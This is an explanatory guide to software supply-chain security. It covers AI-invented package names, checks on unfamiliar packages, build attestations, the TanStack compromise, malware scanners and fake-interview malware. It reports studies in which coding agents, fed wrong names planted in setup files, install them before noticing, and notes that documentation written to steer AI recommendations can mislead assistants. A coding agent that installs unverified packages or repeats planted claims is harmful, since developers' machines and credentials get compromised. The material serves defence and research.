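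In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five newer models the same requests in April 2026. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those names could reach users of several companies' products. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

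Churilov also found that, about six months later, somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, or roughly 1%. At least one of the new packages was malicious. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Some may belong to researchers who claimed the names to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed those packages.

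These figures give a rough idea of how much checking is worthwhile. If a model invents 4% of names and strangers register 1% of those, about one suggestion in 2,500 leads to a stranger's package. If every such package is harmful and installing one leads to a thousand hours of repairs, as in the earlier example, the average loss is 24 minutes per suggestion. If only one in 25 is harmful, the average loss is about one minute. The risk is higher for unfamiliar names, because the average includes all the well-known packages that models get right. Spending a minute or two checking each unfamiliar name is therefore easy to justify, and a longer check makes sense if anything looks wrong.

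Models also invent version numbers. SD Times reports that Sonatype analyzed 37,000 AI upgrade recommendations and found that 27.75% were for versions that did not exist. An invented version wastes time but is less dangerous than an invented package name, since a stranger normally can't publish a new version of someone else's package.

### Agents that can look names up

An agent can avoid most of these mistakes only if it searches the web first. Spira and colleagues asked a coding agent to download five recent GitHub projects by name, using three different models and various wordings. In the 1,381 runs that produced a usable address, the address was wrong 6.6% of the time when the agent had searched first and 99.1% of the time when it hadn't. The agent skipped the search in 32% of these runs, and about 36% of all the addresses were wrong. The rate for ordinary packages is probably much lower,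 because the study tested GitHub addresses rather than package names and used recent projects, which are hardest for models.

Small changes in the wording of a request affected whether the agent searched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never searched when told to "clone" a project, but usually did when asked to print the command for cloning it. Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite. A developer can check whether the agent looked anything up by reading its log or asking for the page where it found the name, since a confident answer doesn't show that it did.

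Park found in 2025 that coding agents invented about half as many package names as models without tools. This may overstate the agents' advantage, because Park tested them only on the ten tasks where the models without tools had done worst, and those models might also have done better on a second try.

Agents can also copy a wrong package name from a project's instructions. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, planted wrong names in the setup files of test projects and asked agents to install everything the projects needed. The agents caught obvious misspellings in nearly every run but did less well with plausible variants such as `azurecore` for the real `azure-core`. The coding tool Cursor installed the wrong package in 28 of 30 runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. In 68 of the 91 runs in which an agent installed a wrong package, it noticed the problem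 afterwards, when the package's code could already have run. None of the four tools tested automatically checked names against the registry.

Asking another model for a second opinion is of limited help. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave a larger Llama model 85 requests that a smaller one had failed, and the larger model failed on 71 of them too. Spracklen and colleagues found that some models could recognise package names they had made up with about 80% accuracy, but a model that relies on its training data has no information about who registered a name last week.

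Better models will not remove the need to check. *Package Hallucinations* reports that further training cut one model's invented packages by more than 80% but made its code worse. *YUL* (2026) points out that a lower rate doesn't guarantee that invented packages stay out of a project.

### Two invented names that spread

In early 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that AI models repeatedly generated instructions to install a Python package, `huggingface-cli`, that did not exist. The real tool, from the AI company Hugging Face, is part of the `huggingface_hub` package. Lanyado published an empty package under the invented name, and Durnas reports that it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba had copied the wrong command into the instructions for one of its public projects, so people who never asked an AI model could also have followed it.

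A package can have more downloads than users, since one company's automated systems may download it many times a day. But even a small fraction of 30,000 downloads would have given an attacker plenty of machines.

The package name `react-codeshift` first appeared in a set of 47 instruction files that an AI model wrote for coding agents. It combines the names of two real tools for rewriting JavaScript code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Other people copied the files into their own projects, and someone translated them into Japanese. By the time Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido claimed the name in January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories, the online folders where programmers keep their code.

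According to Durnas, who also works for Aikido, the 237 repositories only contained the package's name, and the package got a couple of downloads a day. Durnas attributes these downloads to agents following the instructions, though security scanners that routinely download new packages could also account for some of them. Some accounts exaggerate what happened. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese commentary, says that the 237 repositories downloaded the package.

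### Was the August 2026 flood slopsquatting?

On 5 August 2026, researchers reported a malicious npm package called `bigops-backend`. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* linked it to a much larger group, which had 846 components by then. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* lists 789 different packages in 865 versions. The attacker spread them over many accounts with random-looking names. Each account published only a few packages, so removing one made little difference.

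The packages ran a hidden program that could keep running after installation. Anyone who installed one should treat the machine as compromised, even after deleting the package. Sonatype advises cleaning the machine before replacing its passwords and keys, since malware that is still running could steal the new ones.

The attacker seems to have generated names automatically by joining terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" to other words. One was similar to `dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery`. Slopsquatting depends on AI models suggesting the name, so automatic generation alone doesn't qualify. Sonatype doesn't use the term and gives no evidence that any model suggested these names.

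Some of the names look more like those of a company's private packages. In a dependency confusion attack, someone publishes a public package under a private package's name and gives it a high version number, because some installers choose the highest version they find. Many packages in the flood had version numbers starting with 35, which would fit this kind of attack, but we can only guess at the attacker's aim. Either way, a developer can treat the number as a warning, because few legitimate projects reach version 35 within days of their first release.

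### Why existence in the registry proves nothing

The usual advice is to check that a suggested package exists. If it doesn't, the developer is safe for the moment. If it does, it may be the attacker's package, or an unrelated one that happens to have the name. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that models had wrongly suggested, and found all four on PyPI:

| Suggested name | What Schipper found on PyPI | What the developer probably wanted |
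|---|---|---|
| `tabula` | A tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012 | `tabula-py`, which extracts tables from PDFs |
| `haystack` | A tool for searching a program's memory, last updated in 2017 | `haystack-ai`, for building AI applications |
| `faiss` | A single release from 2019 | `faiss-cpu`, which is still maintained |
| `pil` | A package with no recent releases | `pillow`, for working with images |

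These names come from Raj and Sahu, who found that half of the suggestions their software flagged as invented were already on PyPI. They go too far in describing these packages as squats or poor imitations, because their software flagged suspicious names or sparse details and did not establish that anyone had published the packages in bad faith. An abandoned package can still be the wrong one to install.

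A missing name doesn't prove that the model made a mistake, either. Python code can load a package under a different name from the one used to install it. A program that contains `import PIL`, for example, needs the package `pillow`. Churilov removed 26 names from an earlier list of shared inventions because they came only from correct code like this. Companies also use private packages that are absent from public registries. Schipper's coding agents had tried to install 34 names in a month, and the only one missing was a private tool that Schipper had written.

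If a package name isn't in the registry, the developer should find out what the code needs. Retrying the install command later is risky, because someone may have registered the name by then.

### Five checks, starting outside the registry

The developer can do all of these in a web browser without installing anything. The first is the most useful.

1. **Confirm the name on the project's own site.** The developer should look for the official installation instructions and copy the name from there. It is safer to reach the site through a trusted source, such as the documentation of a tool already in use, than through a link from the model or the package's page. *Secure or Suspect* looked at packages for the programming language Go and found that more than half of the GitHub addresses its models gave were invented. This check can show that the name belongs to the intended project. It fails if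 the official instructions are wrong, as Alibaba's were, or if an attacker has built a convincing site. Some small, honest packages have no site beyond their source code.
2. **Look at the age.** The registry shows when each version came out. A package that claims to be a well-known tool but first appeared last week is probably an imitation. Churchill describes an engineer at the software company Softjourn who stopped before installing a package because its source code had been online for only a few days. Churchill gives few details, but the check is easy to repeat. An attacker can defeat it by waiting. Every honest project is new at some point too, so a recent date is a reason to look further and not proof of fraud.
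3. **Look at the maintainer.** The account that publishes the package should be the one named by the project, or one that publishes the project's other packages. An unknown account is a stronger warning if the package claims to come from a large company. Many honest volunteers work alone under a nickname, so neither is suspicious by itself.
4. **Follow the link to the source code, then look for a link back.** The publisher fills in the link on the package's page and can point it at someone else's project. The developer should check that the project's instructions name this exact package. In May 2026, Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) described packages with false links to company code, documentation and task lists.
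5. **See who depends on it.** If an established project with its own maintainers uses the package, someone else has probably chosen it deliberately. The number of dependants matters less than who they are. A useful new package may have none.

To separate real packages from suspect ones, Raj and Sahu's software got 82% of its information from the number of maintainers and whether the package had a GitHub link. This suggests that many suspect packages have sparse pages, but an attacker who knows about the test can add another account and a link in a few minutes. A link back from the GitHub project to the package is much harder to fake, because the attacker needs control of the real project.

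If a new package fails the check only because it has no history, the developer can ask its author a question, wait a few weeks, or use an older package. Waiting gives other people time to find harmful code, but it only helps if someone looks. A team can also keep a list of packages it has already checked, so that honest authors don't have to prove themselves to every developer in the company.

### Popularity can be mistaken or bought

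Download counts are weaker evidence than they seem, even though the registry keeps them rather than the publisher. They record how often computers fetched a package but not why, and they include downloads made by mistake. Bagmar and Saraf found that an obsolete Python package called `sklearn` had about 1.8 million downloads in 30 days, although its page tells people to install `scikit-learn` instead. Attackers can attract real downloads too. 張 describes a malicious package, `bigmathutils`, that had more than 10,000 downloads before anyone flagged it. Its publishers released clean versions first and added the harmful code later.

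The number of dependants has the same weakness. More than 960 public lists of required packages include `tdqm`, a misspelling of the popular `tqdm`. Someone can also publish many packages to make a project look important. TechRadar's *Thousands of fake packages flood npm registry in major attack* reports on more than 43,000 spam packages that may have inflated "impact scores" in a scheme that rewards developers.

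GitHub users can star projects to bookmark them or show approval, and many developers treat the number of stars as a sign of quality, but stars can be bought. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, Hao He and colleagues searched public records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that did almost nothing except give stars, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time, much like the network detection that exposes paid reviewers. The researchers found about six million suspected fake stars, many of them on short-lived projects that spread malicious software. Buying stars brought projects more genuine attention for less than two months.

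A developer can open a few of the profiles behind a project's stars. Many empty accounts that starred the project on the same day are a bad sign, though a mention on a popular website can also cause a burst of genuine stars. Fake stars don't necessarily mean the project's maintainers are dishonest, because anyone can buy stars for a project.

Good documentation is no longer much evidence that a project is serious, because a model can produce pages of it in minutes, along with a working example and answers to common questions. According to 張, a group linked to North Korea has written documentation designed to make AI models recommend its malicious packages, and suspected bots have praised some of them on Reddit. If a developer asks an assistant whether such a package is any good, the assistant may repeat the attacker's claims.

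### XZ Utils and two years of useful work

A contributor's history is harder to fake than a page of documentation, but someone patient can build one. For years, one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. In 2021 an account called Jia Tan began sending him improvements. Other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to let someone else help. Jia Tan gradually gained more responsibility and by 2023 was publishing new versions.

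In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a back door that could let an attacker run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it in March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then only a few versions of Linux, mostly test versions, included the altered release.

XZ Utils would have passed all five checks because it had the right name, a long history, a maintainer the project had approved, a link to its real source code and a huge number of dependants. A developer can use these checks to find out whether a package is the intended project, but not whether its maintainers will remain honest.

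Most newcomers who offer a project a lot of help are genuine, and overworked volunteers need them, so it would be unfair to distrust them all. A project can instead have a second person review every release, including releases by trusted members.

### Working through one invented name

Suppose an attacker, not Eriksen, had claimed `react-codeshift` in January 2026. Two weeks later, a coding agent finds the name in an instruction file and asks a developer for permission to install the package. The table shows what the developer might find, and how that could change if the attacker had spent two years building a useful tool under that name.

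| Check | After two weeks | After two years of patient work |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Project's own site | The sites of the two real tools tell people to install `jscodeshift` or `react-codemod` | The same, but the attacker's tool now has a good site of its own |
| Age | Two weeks, although the real tools are years old | Two years, with regular updates |
| Maintainer | An account with no connection to either real tool | An account with a long record of helpful work |
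| Source code | A link to the real `jscodeshift`, whose instructions never mention this package | A working project that links back to the package |
| Dependants | 237 repositories contain the name, nearly all of them copies of the same files | Several real projects that chose the tool |

In the two-week case, the developer can decide from the project's site alone. They refuse the installation, work out which of the real tools the task needs, and correct the instruction file so the agent doesn't try again. Opening three or four of the 237 repositories would show the same text each time, though someone who looked only at the number might be reassured.

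In the two-year case, the site still shows that `react-codeshift` is neither of the tools its name resembles, so a developer who wanted one of those should install that tool instead. But a developer who has compared the tools and prefers the attacker's will find no warning signs left on the package's page, and would have to examine the code itself.

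## Checking how a package was built and what it does

A package that has been safe for years can turn harmful in a single update. Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (November 2026) describes how attackers used hijacked maintainer accounts to publish a malicious version of `bee-js`, an established npm package. In such a case, the name, age, maintainers and dependants are all genuine, so the checks for an unfamiliar package reveal nothing wrong. The developer has to check where the new version's file came from, how it was built, and what it does when it runs.

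### What hashes, signatures and attestations prove

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing a single character changes the whole hash. With the common method SHA-256, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24d and the hash of "Hello" with 185f8d. When a developer first installs a package, the installer usually saves the package's hash in a lockfile, a list of the exact versions that a project uses. If someone later swaps the file, the hashes no longer match and the installation stops.

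A matching hash proves that the file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but the file may already have been harmful then. A hash on a download page is weaker evidence because anyone who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too.

A digital signature proves that someone with a particular secret key approved a file with a particular hash. npm signs every package it distributes, which shows that the file came from npm and that nobody changed it on the way. But npm also signs harmful versions that attackers publish from stolen accounts. A maintainer's own signature is better evidence, but it doesn't help if someone has stolen the key or the maintainer is the attacker. Jia Tan, the contributor who put the back door into XZ Utils, signed the harmful releases with a key the project accepted.

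A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and which build system a package came from. On npm, it typically works like this:

1. The project keeps its source code on a public site such as GitHub, where an automated service builds each release.
2. The service gives each release run a temporary digital pass that identifies the project and the run.
3. The run uses the pass to publish the package, so the project doesn't need to store an npm password. It also uses the pass to get the attestation signed. The attestation contains the package's hash, the exact version of the source code and the name of the release process.
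4. A public log keeps a copy.
5. The developer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the downloaded file.

An attestation would have made the XZ attack harder to hide. Part of the back door was in the release files but not in the public source code, so a release built from that source by an automated service would not have contained that part. An attestation also helps against someone who has stolen only a maintainer's npm login, because they can't produce one from the real project's build. However, it doesn't show whether the source code is harmless or whether anyone interfered with the build.

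### SLSA's build levels

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a public framework for grading how well a build resists tampering. According to SLSA's *Build* specification, level 1 requires only a record of how the project built the package, which is easy to forge. The two higher levels are the ones that matter against an attacker:

- **Level 2** requires a hosted service to build the package and sign the record. Nobody can then alter the package after the build without invalidating the attestation.
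- **Level 3** also protects the package during the build. The service has to stop one run from influencing another, even within the same project, and keep the signing secrets away from the steps that the project's own code controls.

A valid level 2 attestation shows which release process produced a package, but it doesn't rule out tampering with that process while it ran. According to the specification, an attack on level 2 "may be easy to perform".

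### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a popular family of JavaScript packages for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two of each. *Malware in @tanstack packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of security warnings, dates the attack to between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC.

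The attackers proposed a change to the project, as any outsider can, and one of TanStack's automated checks ran the proposed code with more access than it should have had. The code left altered files in a cache that the project's automated runs shared to save time. When the release process next ran, it loaded those files, and the attackers' code used the run's temporary pass to publish the packages, so they didn't need a maintainer's password.

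Because the pass was genuine, all 84 versions had valid attestations that correctly named TanStack's source code and release process. The weakness was well known. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* attributes five earlier cases to automated runs of this kind, which tied for the most common root cause.

The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected version. It searched the machine for passwords and keys, then tried to infect any other npm packages the victim maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reported that the attack reached it the same day. The security company Mandiant began investigating there on 1 June, three weeks later, and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to its users.

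According to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, an outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 to 26 minutes, and TanStack marked the versions as unsafe within the hour. npm removed the files later that evening. devtake, a technology news site, explains that TanStack couldn't withdraw them immediately because npm restricts removing packages that others depend on.

### Did level 3 fail?

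Several reports described the malicious packages as having valid level 3 attestations, which would mean that SLSA's highest build level had failed. SLSA's maintainers say that npm's attestations reach only level 2. TanStack's build let one run alter files that another would use, and it let code inside the build reach the credential used for signing. Level 3 forbids both, so a build service that met its requirements would have blocked this route of attack.

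SLSA's maintainers have an interest in defending their framework, but the specification supports them because it contains both rules. The reports were still right that the attestations were valid and the packages stole passwords. If people who write about security confused the two levels, an ordinary developer who sees a valid attestation is unlikely to know how much protection it offers.

Level 3 also wouldn't stop an attacker who can change the source code. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, describes a September 2026 attack on the npm package `dforge-mcp`. The attacker already had permission to change the project's code, added one harmful line and let the normal build service publish the result. The attestation was valid and correctly identified the attacker's change as the source. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, concluded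 that provenance shows where a package was built, "not whether its source was honest". SLSA has a separate set of levels for source code, which can record whether a second person reviewed a change.

Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of another established package, all of which had valid provenance.

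### The runs that ended in failure

Both automated runs that published the malicious TanStack versions failed. The malware had broken the project's tests, so the normal publishing step never ran, but the attackers' code had already used the pass to publish. New versions from a failed run are suspicious, and an automatic alert could have warned TanStack within minutes, but TanStack had none and learned of the attack from a third party. The tools developers use to verify attestations also don't check whether the run succeeded.

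SLSA's maintainers think an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. The timeline suggests a smaller reduction, because the outside researcher needed at most 26 minutes and much of the remaining delay came from getting npm to remove the files. An alert would help more for a project that nobody outside is watching.

Such an alert would occasionally go off for an honest release, for example if a run publishes a package and then fails to post the announcement. The alert also depends on the attacker making a mistake, because malware that passes the tests leaves no failed run.

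### Waiting before taking new releases

Waiting a few days would have protected developers from the TanStack versions and from the malicious version of `dforge-mcp`, which was the latest for only 35 minutes and 38 seconds. Someone who installed the latest version of `dforge-mcp` at a random moment that week had about a 1 in 280 chance of getting the malicious one. An automated system that fetched the latest version every half hour was certain to get it.

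GitHub, which owns npm, says that since July 2026 its update tool Dependabot has waited at least three days before proposing a new release. A developer who runs an install command can still get a version that is ten minutes old, so a team that wants the protection everywhere also has to set a minimum age in the installer.

The wait is a problem when a release fixes a security hole that attackers are already using. Dependabot therefore proposes security fixes immediately. A team that overrides the wait by hand should first confirm the hole in a security advisory, because an attacker can describe a harmful version as an urgent fix. Sometimes the safest quick response is to go back to an older version, as OSV advised for TanStack until clean releases were ready.

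If everyone waited before installing new releases, malware would probably still be found, because security companies and researchers examine releases without using them in their own products. But some malware stays hidden far longer than any reasonable wait. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages in a campaign that started in August 2023, three years before the article.

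### Fixing versions and rebuilding packages

A team can also pin its packages to specific versions, so that nothing changes until someone decides to update. The last good version of most affected TanStack packages dated from 15 March. A project pinned to that version would still have installed it on 11 May and been safe.

Pinning a package to one version doesn't protect a developer who updates while a harmful version is available. The lockfile then records that version and its correct hash, and every colleague who installs from it gets the same malware. Old versions also accumulate known security holes, so a team needs to update regularly, such as once a fortnight.

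Independent rebuilding tests whether a package matches its source code. Someone outside the project builds the same source on a separate system and compares the result with the published file. At TanStack, the malware was in the cache, not the source code, so a clean rebuild would have produced a different file. A developer who got packages from a trusted rebuilder instead of npm would have avoided the altered build. But rebuilding `dforge-mcp` would have reproduced the malware, because the harmful line was in the source.

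The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces exactly the same file. Many legitimate builds aren't reproducible because they record when they were made or use slightly different tools. A mismatch is a reason to check what differs, not proof of an attack. Making a build reproducible can take a volunteer days of work, so it isn't a sign of dishonesty if a small project hasn't done it.

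### Blocking install scripts and isolating code

Many npm packages include install scripts, small programs that run automatically during installation. The TanStack malware needed one to start, so blocking install scripts would have stopped it from running during installation. npm version 12, released in the summer of 2026, blocks them by default. Some genuine packages need a script to finish setting up, and developers can approve those individually.

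The block doesn't stop malware in a package's ordinary code. The malware in `dforge-mcp` ran only when someone started the program. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that imitated the legitimate `sorted-btree` and ran its malware when a program used one of its normal functions. The security company Checkmarx, which analysed it, thinks attackers are moving away from install scripts because of npm's change. One group of packages is thin evidence for that, especially since 28% of the older malicious npm packages in a benchmark described below already didn't use install scripts.

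A developer can limit what malware steals by installing and testing packages in a container or virtual machine, an environment with no access to the rest of the computer. The TanStack malware would still have run in one, but it would have found no passwords unless someone had put them there. Limiting which internet addresses the environment can reach makes it harder for malware to send anything out.

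Isolation is hardest on systems that publish software or update websites, because they need real keys to do their job and malware that runs there can steal those keys. A team can reduce the risk by installing and testing packages in one step that has no access to the keys, and using the keys in a separate step that runs no outside code.

The table compares the checks on three of these cases.

| Check | TanStack | `dforge-mcp` | `indexed-btree` |
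|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring a valid attestation | No | No | Unknown |
| Waiting three days | Yes | Yes | No, it was on npm for about three months |
| Fixed versions | Yes, unless the team updated that evening | Yes, unless the team updated in those 35 minutes | No, because it was harmful when developers chose it |
| Independent rebuilding | Yes | No | Only if its public source was clean |
| Blocking install scripts | Yes | No | No |
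| Isolation without keys | Limits the theft | Limits the theft | Limits the theft |

### How often malware scanners are right

Malware scanners examine a package's code for signs of harmful behavior. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 scanners on 6,420 malicious package versions, mostly from 2021 to 2025, and 7,288 popular genuine packages. The table shows six of the scanners. Its last column is derived from the study's other figures.

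| Scanner | What it does | Malicious versions caught | Genuine packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| IntelGuard | Has a language model compare the code with reports on known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Looks for suspicious scripts, links and flows of data | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SAP, in its best version | Uses machine learning on a package's statistics | 83.5% | 4.3% |
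| GENIE | Requires strict evidence, such as several kinds of data going to one address | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI, as the researchers rebuilt it | Has a language model judge the code and question its own verdict | 44.4% | 0.7% |

Genuine and malicious packages use many of the same functions. A program that starts another program may be a build tool or a back door, so a scanner that flags every such function catches nearly all malware but also flags most genuine packages. Running the code as part of the scan still leaves many false alarms. When the scanner Packj did this, it caught 95.5% of the malicious packages but also flagged 64% of the genuine ones.

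IntelGuard caught more than twice as much malware as SocketAI, although both used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to how each scanner uses the model. SocketAI tells the model to question its own findings, which often led it to reverse correct verdicts, and it examines only 20 files per package.

These figures may overstate the accuracy of two of the scanners. The researchers used GuardDog to help find the harmful code that their experts then reviewed, so malware that GuardDog detects easily was more likely to be confirmed. IntelGuard draws on a collection of more than 8,000 reports, some of which may describe packages in the test. But popular packages cause more false positives than ordinary ones, so the false positive rates may be lower in everyday use.

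Scanners also get worse with age. One version of SAP caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% from 2023. Its detection rate fell because malware had become shorter and simpler, and so looked more like legitimate code, not because attackers had learned to hide their code better. GuardDog's detection rate fell similarly but recovered when its developers updated its rules.

### Newer language models and large files

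*CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 4,884 JavaScript files from npm packages, half of them malicious. Each model judged the files both in a single step and in three steps based on Socket's commercial scanner. The ranges cover all six combinations of model and method.

| | All 4,884 files | The 512 files over 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files missed | 7–12% | 28–40% |
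| Genuine files flagged | 0–0.5% | 0–1.2% |
| Files the scanner could analyse | 97–99% | 69–86% |

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and a model can take in only a limited number at once. Scanners often skip files that are too long, so an attacker can hide malware by making the file very large. The researchers counted every skipped malicious file as missed. The main malicious file in the TanStack packages was about 2.3 megabytes, or about 575,000 tokens at the study's rough rate of 250,000 tokens per megabyte, which is too many for some models.

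The researchers built a tool, also called CASHEWS, that decodes and shortens files before they go to the model. With it, the scanners could analyse nearly all the large files and missed 16% to 22% of the malicious ones. But on the full collection, some scanners missed slightly more with the tool than without it, so it is best used only on large files. All the researchers work for Socket, which sells a scanner, and one is also at a university.

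The three-step method missed only about a tenth of the malware in Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' test, while SocketAI missed more than half in Guo and colleagues' test. The first test used newer models, but the tests also differed in other ways. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues used only malware with a harmful JavaScript file and gave the scanner that file. Guo and colleagues gave the scanner whole packages, and 21% of the malicious ones had no harmful JavaScript, only a harmful install command. Neither figure measures how many harmful updates to established packages a scanner would catch.

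### What the error rates mean in daily use

Half or nearly half of the packages in these tests were malicious, a far higher share than on a registry. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that its developers ran on new PyPI packages for 37 days. It examined 91,949 packages and found an average of 2.48 malicious ones a day, or about one in 1,000 overall, though nobody knows how many it missed. The developers had set it to flag only about 0.1% of genuine packages. It raised two false alarms a day, so about 55% of the packages it flagged were malicious.

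At the same base rate, a batch of 100,000 packages would contain about 100 malicious ones. At its benchmark error rates, IntelGuard would catch 94 of them and flag about 1,480 genuine packages, so only 6% of its flags would be right. GuardDog's figure would be about 3.5%. Some of the newer models flagged almost none of the 2,442 genuine files in their test, but that sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, about half of their flags would be wrong.

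Using two scanners can help if they make different mistakes. Guo and colleagues found that flagging a package only when both GuardDog and IntelGuard flagged it cut the share of genuine packages flagged to about 0.4%, but also cut the share of malware caught to 86%. Flagging every package that either GuardDog or Packj flagged worked poorly, because Packj added 665 correct flags and about 6,000 false ones.

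A false alarm can hurt an honest maintainer, whose users may see a security warning about a harmless package. A person should look at the code before a company blocks a package publicly or reports it. Comparing the new version with the previous one can help. Doing so with an affected TanStack package would have revealed a huge new file of unreadable code.

### A procedure for a small team

A team of a few developers can set most of this up in an afternoon, without buying anything.

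1. Save a lockfile with the project and install from it with a command that refuses to depart from it. For npm, that is `npm ci`.
2. Set a minimum age of at least three days for new releases. Allow exceptions only for fixes that a security advisory confirms, and have a second person agree.
3. Keep install scripts off and approve the few that the project needs by name. Read the script before approving it.
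4. Install and test packages in a container that holds no passwords or keys.
5. Run `npm audit signatures` after updating. It checks npm's signatures and any attestations. If a package has always had an attestation and its new version has none, wait and ask the maintainers. They may only have changed their build service.
6. When news of an attack breaks, search the lockfile for the affected versions. If one was installed, treat the machine as compromised, clean it and then replace every password and key it could reach.

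A free scanner such as GuardDog takes a few seconds per package and is worth using when a developer wants to skip the waiting period. The team doesn't need to rebuild packages or run several scanners.

### A procedure for a large organisation

A large organisation has more machines to protect and probably publishes packages of its own. It can also afford people to investigate alarms.

1. **Use one entrance.** All developers and automated systems should get packages from an internal registry, which holds back new releases for the waiting period. A log of which machine installed what, and when, lets the security team find affected machines within minutes of a warning.
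2. **Scan at the entrance.** If 2,000 new releases arrive each week, GuardDog alone would raise about 50 false alarms. Requiring IntelGuard to agree would reduce them to about eight, but the pair would miss around 14% of malware instead of 10%. The team can choose the stricter setting for packages that reach customer data.
3. **Check what the attestation contains.** The registry should accept a package only if the attestation names the expected source code and build process. This would not have stopped the TanStack versions, but it stops impostors and releases made with only a stolen login. Packages without attestations need another route, such as a review, since many honest projects don't produce them.
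4. **Rebuild the most important packages** from source on isolated systems, and investigate any that come out different. Paying maintainers to make their builds reproducible helps everyone who uses the package.
5. **Keep a fast lane for urgent fixes.** Name people who can approve one within hours after comparing it with the previous version.
6. **Protect the packages it publishes.** Release runs should use a build service that meets level 3 and never share a cache with code from outsiders. npm's staged publishing, available since May 2026, holds each new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. An alert should go off whenever a failed run publishes something. According to heise's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack has since turned off its shared caches and removed the risky type of automated run.

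## Checking an employer and its coding test

Employers often send programmers a coding test, a small project to download, run and improve. The code comes straight from a stranger, so no registry has scanned it, and an applicant who refuses to run it may not get the job. Some fraudsters take advantage of this by posing as employers. Applicants therefore have to judge whether the company, the interviewer and the code are genuine, usually with less time and money than employers have for spotting fake applicants.

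### How the fraud works and why it targets developers

Fake employers make contact on job sites, professional networks and forums. On 26 May 2026, a user called Maxwell posted in the jobs channel of an online community run by the software company Elastic, looking for an experienced developer to help upgrade an online shop. Maxwell moved conversations with interested people to private messages, where other members couldn't see them and give a warning, and asked them to complete a test challenge. The project Maxwell sent stole files and passwords from any machine that ran it, and left a back door. Elastic found no evidence that Maxwell was targeting its users specifically, and warns that any open forum for developers could attract the same fraud.

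Developers make good targets because they are used to running unfamiliar code and their computers often hold keys to company systems. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, points out that a genuine coding interview also involves building something, running it and adding outside code, so a request to do this isn't suspicious in itself.

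Malware from a fake interview can also spread to other developers. Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* describes a campaign in which the malware got into victims' own repositories, then infected developers who trusted those repositories but had never spoken to a fake recruiter.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it. Binance published a report on 3 November, which *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes at length. The report refers to three engineers as A, B and C.

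In June, engineer A, who worked on Binance's wallet systems, searched online for Homebrew, a program for installing other software on a Mac. He clicked an advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the advertisement appeared above the real version in the search results. Binance noticed the problem, replaced the computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were.

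Engineer B was looking for a new job. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted him on a legitimate job site, where his profile showed he worked at Binance. A supposed HR representative held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, adds that B had a video call with the supposed chief executive. The company did not exist. Near the end of the second interview, B was told to download an assignment onto his work computer. Malware ran while he was setting up the project, and his security software missed it.

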